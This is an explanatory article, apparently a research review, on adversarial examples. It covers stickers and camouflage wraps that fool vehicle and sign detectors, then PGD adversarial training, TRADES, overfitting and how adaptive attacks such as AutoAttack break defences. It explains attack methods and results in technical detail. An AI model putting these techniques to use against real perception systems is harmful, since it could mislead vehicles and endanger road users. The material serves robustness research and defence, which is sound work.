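These results can't show how much of the gap comes from memory, because the tests differ in many other ways. The new method is probably a stronger attack than the older ones. In a digital comparison on stop signs, it fooled eight research detectors in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack. The car models may also differ. Testing hiding and appearing attacks made by the same method on one car, at the same speed, would remove much of this uncertainty, but neither group did so.

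There is also some doubt about how wrong the cars were. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign of the relevant type in various pictures. For the new attack, 21% said yes, making the same mistake as the detector, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Most people did not make this mistake, so the pictures still meet the usual definition of an adversarial example.

Neither study covers attacks that make one sign read as another, as the original RP2 stickers did. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If the stored reading is kept, the reading from furthest away determines the outcome, but if it is replaced, a speed limit depends on the reading from closest to the sign. Morgulis and colleagues did make a real car misread one speed limit as another, but did not investigate what the car stored.

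### Wrapping a whole vehicle

Other researchers have tried to hide the car by covering it in a pattern that stops detectors from recognising a vehicle. Most had tested this only in simulation or on scale models. *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, March 2026) tested a wrap on a full-size Peugeot 307. The team took 394 daytime photos of the car, with and without the wrap, from different sides, from two distances and from a rooftop. They then ran six public research detectors on the photos, none of them a commercial driver-assistance system.

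| Detector | Car missed, no wrap | Car missed, wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |

YOLOv5, the worst affected detector, still found the wrapped car in 83% of cases. Two detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. The team took the two sets of photos about a week apart, and differences in light or camera position could easily shift the results by a few percentage points in either direction, so the small increases in miss rate for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are weak evidence of an effect. The increase for YOLOv5 is probably real, and average precision fell at least slightly for all six detectors.

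The same kind of camouflage had a much larger effect in simulation, where it raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.78% to 59.50% and RT-DETR's from 13.09% to 63.27%. The simulated cars were harder to detect even without camouflage, so part of the gap may come from the images rather than the wrap. Di and colleagues also had to adapt a pattern they had designed for a different car and an older detector, YOLOv3, and they think adapting and enlarging the pattern weakened it. They tested only this one adapted pattern, so other wraps might work better.

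The wrap left the windows, wheels and lights uncovered, and detectors could often recognise the car from these. In pictures from a drone, which show mostly roof, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. The team took only 26 such pictures and give examples from them but no success rate. As daylight faded, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in only 7.6% of cases, perhaps because the camera could no longer pick up the pattern's fine detail.

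A public demonstration at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 seemed to go much better. Bill Swearingen, who runs a project called noRecognition, had a 2009 Toyota Yaris, covered in one of his patterns, driven past a Flock roadside camera, which reads number plates and logs passing vehicles. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective". According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

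That verdict comes from the pattern's inventor, who did not say how many runs it was based on. He also has a commercial interest, since Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions a Kickstarter campaign showing a T-shirt with the patterns. The YouTube car channel Donut Media helped with the wrap and filmed its own tests.

In September, Carscoops (2026) published a less favorable report on those tests. The camera's software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said that it would not save a picture below 75% confidence. The camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. This is consistent with Di and colleagues' finding that a detector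 could often detect the Peugeot from its uncovered parts.

The Flock camera watches traffic from a fixed position and has no part in driving, so its failure to log a car does not show that another car's emergency braking would miss the Yaris. Neither the Peugeot study nor the demonstration tested whether it would.

### From a wrong sign to a wrong action

In all the sign tests on production cars, the researchers recorded what the car displayed or what its sign-recognition system reported, not whether the car braked or changed speed. In many cars the sign display only informs the driver, who can also see the road. The consequences could be more direct in a car that acts on signs by itself, and Wang and colleagues cite Tesla as an example.

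Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the earlier appearing attacks they used for comparison. They attribute the difference to the car recognising the new picture from much further away, early enough to act on it, while it recognised SIB's only at short range.

Neither these studies nor the reports on the wrapped Toyota attribute any real-world crash to an adversarial sign or wrap. The sign tests took place on a closed track, on an empty car park roof and, for the 97% result, in what Ma and colleagues describe as real-world driving conditions.

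## How PGD adversarial training works

Most of the models attacked above had learned only from ordinary images. PGD adversarial training instead attacks each batch of images during training and teaches the model to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack, but the resulting networks failed against multi-step attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and stated precisely what the training should achieve.

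### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues look for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst damage the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label, D for the distribution of images and labels, and L for the loss. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an l-infinity norm of at most 8/255. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ in S that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over D.

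Suppose the worst allowed perturbation lowers the probability of "stop sign" from 0.9 to 0.01. Ordinary training computes the loss on the unperturbed image, gets about 0.1, and hardly changes the weights. The adversarial training objective uses the perturbed image, where the loss is about 4.6.

### One round of training

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the method approximates it with PGD:

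1. The program takes a batch of training images and adds a random amount, between −ε and +ε, to every pixel value.
2. With the weights fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered image. It then moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε away from the original, the program resets it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. A similar reset keeps values within the valid range of 0 to 255.
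4. It repeats the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the final altered images and their true labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss.

The next batch then faces an attack on the updated weights. In symbols, the gradient step and projection are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

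where Π is the projection back into the budget around the original image x. This is Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method with a random start.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. With this budget, a pixel whose original value is 120 has to stay between 112 and 128. The table shows how it changes over the seven steps in three cases.

| Case | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
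|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the original value, gradient always positive | 120 | 122 | 124 | 126 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Starts 5 below, gradient always positive | 115 | 117 | 119 | 121 | 123 | 125 | 127 | 128 |
| Starts at the original value, gradient turns negative after step 5 | 120 | 122 | 124 | 126 | 128 | 128 | 126 | 124 |

In the first case, the pixel reaches its limit after four steps. Steps five to seven would each take it to 130, but the projection puts it back at 128 each time. If every pixel behaved like this, PGD would give the same result as the one-step attack. The extra steps help because a deep network is not linear. As the other pixels change, the gradient for this one can change sign, as in the third case, and PGD can then move this pixel's value in the other direction.

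### Why training on the altered images should help

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and there is a single worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. A small gradient step that lowers the ordinary loss there therefore also lowers the worst-case loss.

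Neither condition quite holds. Common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the worst perturbation in the budget. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates the second with a one-layer network in which the attack can stop at an input where the gradient is zero, although a worse input exists. The weight update computed there is also zero, so training stops making progress.

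A further problem is that several perturbations can tie for the highest loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts a later finding that an update based on only one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose perturbations A and B give losses of 1 + w and 1 − w, where w is a weight that is currently zero. Training on A alone might lower w to −0.1. The loss at A would then fall to 0.9, but the loss at B, and therefore the worst-case loss, would rise from 1 to 1.1.

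The loss on attacked training images nevertheless fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. The random start probably helps with ties, because the attack can find A in one pass through the data and B in the next.

### Does resisting PGD mean resisting other attacks?

Mądry and colleagues argue that a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that relies only on gradients of the loss. A network trained against a different attack might resist only that attack.

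Their main evidence comes from repeating the attack. For several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget and continued each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the budget and nearly at right angles to one another. Each image therefore seems to have many different worst perturbations that are about equally bad, and PGD finds one of them from almost any starting point. Since 100,000 runs found nothing much worse, another gradient-based attack probably wouldn't either.

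Mądry and colleagues call this a conjecture. They accept that isolated perturbations with a much higher loss may exist, but think first-order methods would struggle to find them. If PGD reached such a perturbation from one starting point in ten million, 100,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The restarts also test only PGD, so they can't show what an attack would find if it used a different loss function or didn't use the model's gradients. Biggio and colleagues had already shown with their flat networks that a gradient search can fail where a better-designed one succeeds.

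The choice of loss matters because an attacker wants the classifier to output a wrong label, and high cross-entropy is only a proxy for that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that attacks that maximise such proxies, including PGD, make trained classifiers look more robust than they are.

### What a perfect solution would guarantee

If the worst-case loss for an image is below 0.69, the network gives the true label a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify the image. A network that achieved this on all images would be perfectly robust to attacks in S, but it would offer no guarantee against a sticker, which exceeds the budget.

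Training does not provide this guarantee. A low loss under PGD does not prove that the loss is also low for perturbations the attack missed. Training also controls the loss only on the training images. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the worst-case loss never got close to zero for most images.

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST accuracy, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, budget 8/255 |
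|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

*The strongest PGD used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10.*

These were large improvements in 2017. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified only 3.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the 20-step attack. But accuracy kept falling as the attacker put in more effort, which is in some tension with the idea that every run of PGD reaches a similar loss. Inputs with similar losses can still fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so a small increase in loss can lower accuracy by several points.

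The MNIST result is also partly due to the digits being almost pure black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters set every value below some threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. This method does not work for colour photographs. When the researchers built these features into an MNIST network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

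### The role of model size

A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than one that only has to separate clean images, because the boundary must avoid a small box around each image. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust networks to need more capacity. Their smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer, could learn the task from ordinary images, but after PGD training it gave every image the same label.

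For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider.

| Network and training | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, one-step examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
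| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Under PGD training, the wider network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, so size mainly helped recover accuracy on ordinary images in this experiment. Later research found a stronger effect on robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust accuracy as much more sensitive than clean accuracy to a model's size and design.

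The networks trained on one-step examples were more accurate under the one-step attack than on clean images, but failed completely against PGD. One gradient step produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to other perturbations.

### The price in clean accuracy

PGD training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, including Mądry, asked whether better training could avoid this loss. They found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, particularly on MNIST, because the altered images act as extra data, but that it lowers clean accuracy with the full training sets.

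"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate on ordinary inputs and robust to adversarial perturbations. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features each have a mean of η times the label, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time.

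An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move that average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Combining the features doesn't solve the problem. Of every 100 inputs, about 5 have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get only one input in 100 wrong, so it must get at least 4 of these 5 right. It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they conflict with the strong one. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95 inputs by reversing their weak features, and the classifier will then get at least 80% of them wrong, leaving at most 19 correct. If the classifier's single clean error was among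 the 5 inputs with a misleading strong feature, it must follow the features whenever they all agree. Reversing the weak features of these 5 makes all their features agree on the wrong label, so the classifier gets all 5 wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general result that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this problem.

More data or a better algorithm would not resolve this conflict, because it comes from the data distribution. Photographs may not resemble this problem, however. People recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 with or without small perturbations, which suggests that strong features exist, though a model may still get its last few points of accuracy from weak ones.

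Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a more favourable result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, for two-class problems and classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. They compare the robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible without an attacker, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two shapes. This distance is at most proportional to the budget ε, or to its square root if the Bayes classifier is less regular, so a small budget moves the boundary only a little. The result is consistent with the 2018 one because a small shift can still change many labels if many inputs lie close to the boundary. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the budget is as large as the difference between the two classes' average weak features.

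Measurements suggest that robust models still lose substantial accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14.0 points, based on ten models, when Bunzel counted only exact design matches.

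This comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel says it does. The figures for ordinary models come from many publications with different training methods, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data. That extra data probably makes the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the training method, however. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a method that, compared with standard adversarial training, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used adversarial training from the start to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web. Earlier attempts had only briefly fine-tuned a finished CLIP model on ImageNet. The new model was much more robust and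 could still recognise categories it had not been specifically trained on.

### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave developers a way to choose the balance between the two. They split a classifier's robust error into natural error, the share of clean inputs it gets wrong, and boundary error, the share it gets right but that an allowed perturbation could push across a decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images, and the strongest attack raised its total error to 54.2%, so boundary error was at least 41.5% and accounted for most of the total.

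The TRADES method gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second penalises any difference between the network's output for x and its output for an altered version x′ within the budget. This pushes the decision boundary away from the image. The second term does not use the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. A larger value of 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

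| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As robust accuracy increases, each further point reduces clean accuracy more. Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5.

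With a larger network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% robust accuracy under the same attack. Much of this large gap turned out to depend on when the researchers stopped training rather than on the method.

### Robust overfitting

Long training can make an adversarially trained network less robust on test images, whereas an ordinary network usually keeps improving or at least does not get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy dropped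 from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

Plain PGD training reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% when Rice and colleagues kept the network from the point in training where it performed best. This was as good as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy also fell, to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the reported gains of newer algorithms over PGD training. Both peak figures are slightly inflated because the best networks were chosen by their scores on the test images.

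Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, but only training with additional unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping on its own. Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to networks gradually forgetting features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead attributes it to the objective, in which attacker and defender use the same stand-in loss. It reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker aims directly at misclassification.

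### The cost in computation

Adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs eight gradient calculations per batch, seven to alter the images and one to update the weights, while ordinary training needs only one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the slowdown at a factor roughly equal to the number of attack steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

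Larger models and datasets multiply this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model with 300 million computer-generated images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From the trend across many training runs, they estimated that matching human robustness with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. They concluded that scaling alone was impractical, so progress would have to come from better algorithms and network designs.

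Several recent methods reduce the computation needed, though by modest factors. Some attack only the most informative images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) reports robustness comparable to full PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cut training time on CIFAR-100 from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes, with higher robust accuracy than full PGD training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids calculating gradients for the image and takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. This saves a lot of computation on MNIST, where 40 steps are customary, but less where seven or ten are enough.

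### One-step training and its sudden failures

Returning to a single step takes the least compute. Wong and colleagues found that one-step training can work after all if each perturbation starts from a random point, as in PGD. They also used general techniques for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and compared the methods on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
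|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| "Free" training, fast techniques | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| Seven-step PGD, fast techniques | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| Seven-step PGD, as published in 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |

*The 2017 figures come from a different network and a weaker test attack.*

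"Free" training, an earlier method, uses each gradient calculation twice, to update both the perturbation and the weights.

Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as being as effective as PGD training. It matches the 2017 PGD result in about a four-hundredth of the time, but most of that saving comes from fast training techniques that also work with PGD. Those techniques alone cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 69, and PGD then beat one-step training by nearly five points. Going from seven steps to one cut the time by a further factor of less than six.

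The zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network loses its resistance to PGD almost all at once, whereas in robust overfitting the decline is gradual. It still resists the one-step attack used in training, so the training loss doesn't show the failure.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes a run of plain one-step training in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the data and the next. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every few batches, and found that the main drop took only about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, so testing with that attack would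 have been badly misleading.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

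This explanation suggests a remedy. After each pass through the data, the program uses PGD to check robustness on a separate set of images. If robustness has dropped sharply, the program replaces the current weights with the average. A modified one-step method with these resets did not collapse in any run, whereas without them it collapsed in half its runs on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the method with resets reached a robust accuracy of 27.15%, 0.25 points better than the multi-step comparison method, with about half the computation. The resets did not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, because there the average eventually drifts too. The explanation is therefore less complete for plain one-step training, where Pan measured the collapse, than for the modified method.

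## How adaptive attacks test a defence, and how much robustness remains

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step adversarial examples. These networks labelled more than 90% of images correctly under the one-step attack but none under PGD. High robust accuracy can therefore mean only that the attack was too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist. Researchers try to rule this out with adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence.

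### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine papers claimed some resistance to white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that their design gave gradient-based attacks no useful direction to follow but did not eliminate adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found three ways that defences obfuscate gradients.

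Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 sets six of them to one. Raising the value to 0.67 changes none of them, so the gradient is zero, although raising it to 0.71 would set a seventh to one.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as how to resize and pad each image before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one choice can be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye had helped develop for printed objects, deals with this by averaging the gradient over many choices.

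Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of calculation. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to adjust an image step by step until it looks more typical. Backpropagation multiplies one factor for each step. Over a hundred steps, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, and factors of 1.5 enlarge it about 4 × 10¹⁷ times.

Athalye and colleagues got around all three problems by replacing the bad gradients with usable approximations. One was the straight-through estimator, which Xu and colleagues later applied to a printer and camera. Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly. The table shows some of the results.

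| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

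Some of the original tests were weak in obvious ways. One team tested a randomised network against an attack that took only one gradient step, and another dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

### Why PGD adversarial training held up

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network below the reported figure. Gradient attacks worked normally on it, probably because the training itself depends on useful gradients, and because training against several steps from a random start makes it much harder for the network to defeat the attack without becoming robust than training against a single step does.

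Adversarial training gives less robustness when the attack used in training is poor, as thermometer encoding shows. Its designers combined it with adversarial training but used their own attack, which worked badly on the encoding's on/off switches. The combined defence had 30% robust accuracy, against 47% for PGD training without any encoding.

The other defence that held up under re-testing, cascade adversarial training, is a variant of the same approach. At half the usual perturbation budget, it kept about 15% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70%. It held up because the original tests were sound and the claims modest, so a defence can pass a re-test even if the model is not very robust.

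Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a failed test:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

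Each of the five signs shows that the attack has gone wrong, because an attacker who knows more, or who may change more, should never do worse. Finding none of them is much weaker evidence that the attack worked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case. The 2018 paper had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

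### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a model with no defence. They told the designers of all thirteen before publishing, and every team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

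Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defences would fail. But they reported every defence they had selected, so they did not drop any that held up.

Many evaluations failed because the team reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Others failed because the team built an attack so complicated that nobody could tell why it didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were consistently simpler and used only well-known techniques.

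Another common fault was a loss function that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose a defence classifies images and also rejects suspicious ones. An attack must then fool the classifier and avoid rejection. If the test adds together a score for each, an image that fools the classifier with high confidence can get a high total while the defence still rejects it. Even a perfect search for the highest total could therefore return an image that fails as an attack.

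In several of the papers, the researchers reported that their defence worked best when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. If experts must spend weeks on each defence before anyone can trust its score, there is no quick way to compare hundreds of them.

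### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) offered a partial solution, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing the settings badly. The attacks work in different ways, so a defence that defeats one by accident will probably not defeat the rest.

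| Component | How it searches | What it helps to rule out | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with a rescaled loss | The same, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | A gradient that vanishes because the model is very confident | under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | A failure specific to raising the loss within a fixed budget | 59 points |
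| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores | Useless gradients | 70 points |

*The last column gives the component's largest gap behind the best of the four on any one model.*

The 89 points come from a network that had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under Auto-PGD with the rescaled loss. Cross-entropy can fail this badly because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1. If a network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and −1, the top class has a probability of about 0.7 and the gradient is useful. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it makes the other probabilities so small that the computer stores them as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

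Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the scores before softmax:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the first class is the true one, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or −1/3, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change it. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the highest score. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets particular wrong labels.

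Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. The ranking also changed. A 2019 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, below Mądry and colleagues' network, which fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training.

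### Why an image has to survive every attack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model labels it correctly under all four of its attacks. In an example with five images and three attacks, "right" means the model still gives the correct label.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
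| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The model keeps at least 60% accuracy under each attack, but an attacker is not obliged to use the same one on every image. Somebody with the model can try all three in advance and keep whichever works, which succeeds on four images out of five. For n images, with c equal to 1 if the model is right about image i under attack a and 0 otherwise, the formula is

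$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\, c_{i,a}$$

The minimum comes inside the sum because the attacker chooses separately for each image. Averaging first and then taking the lowest average would give 60%.

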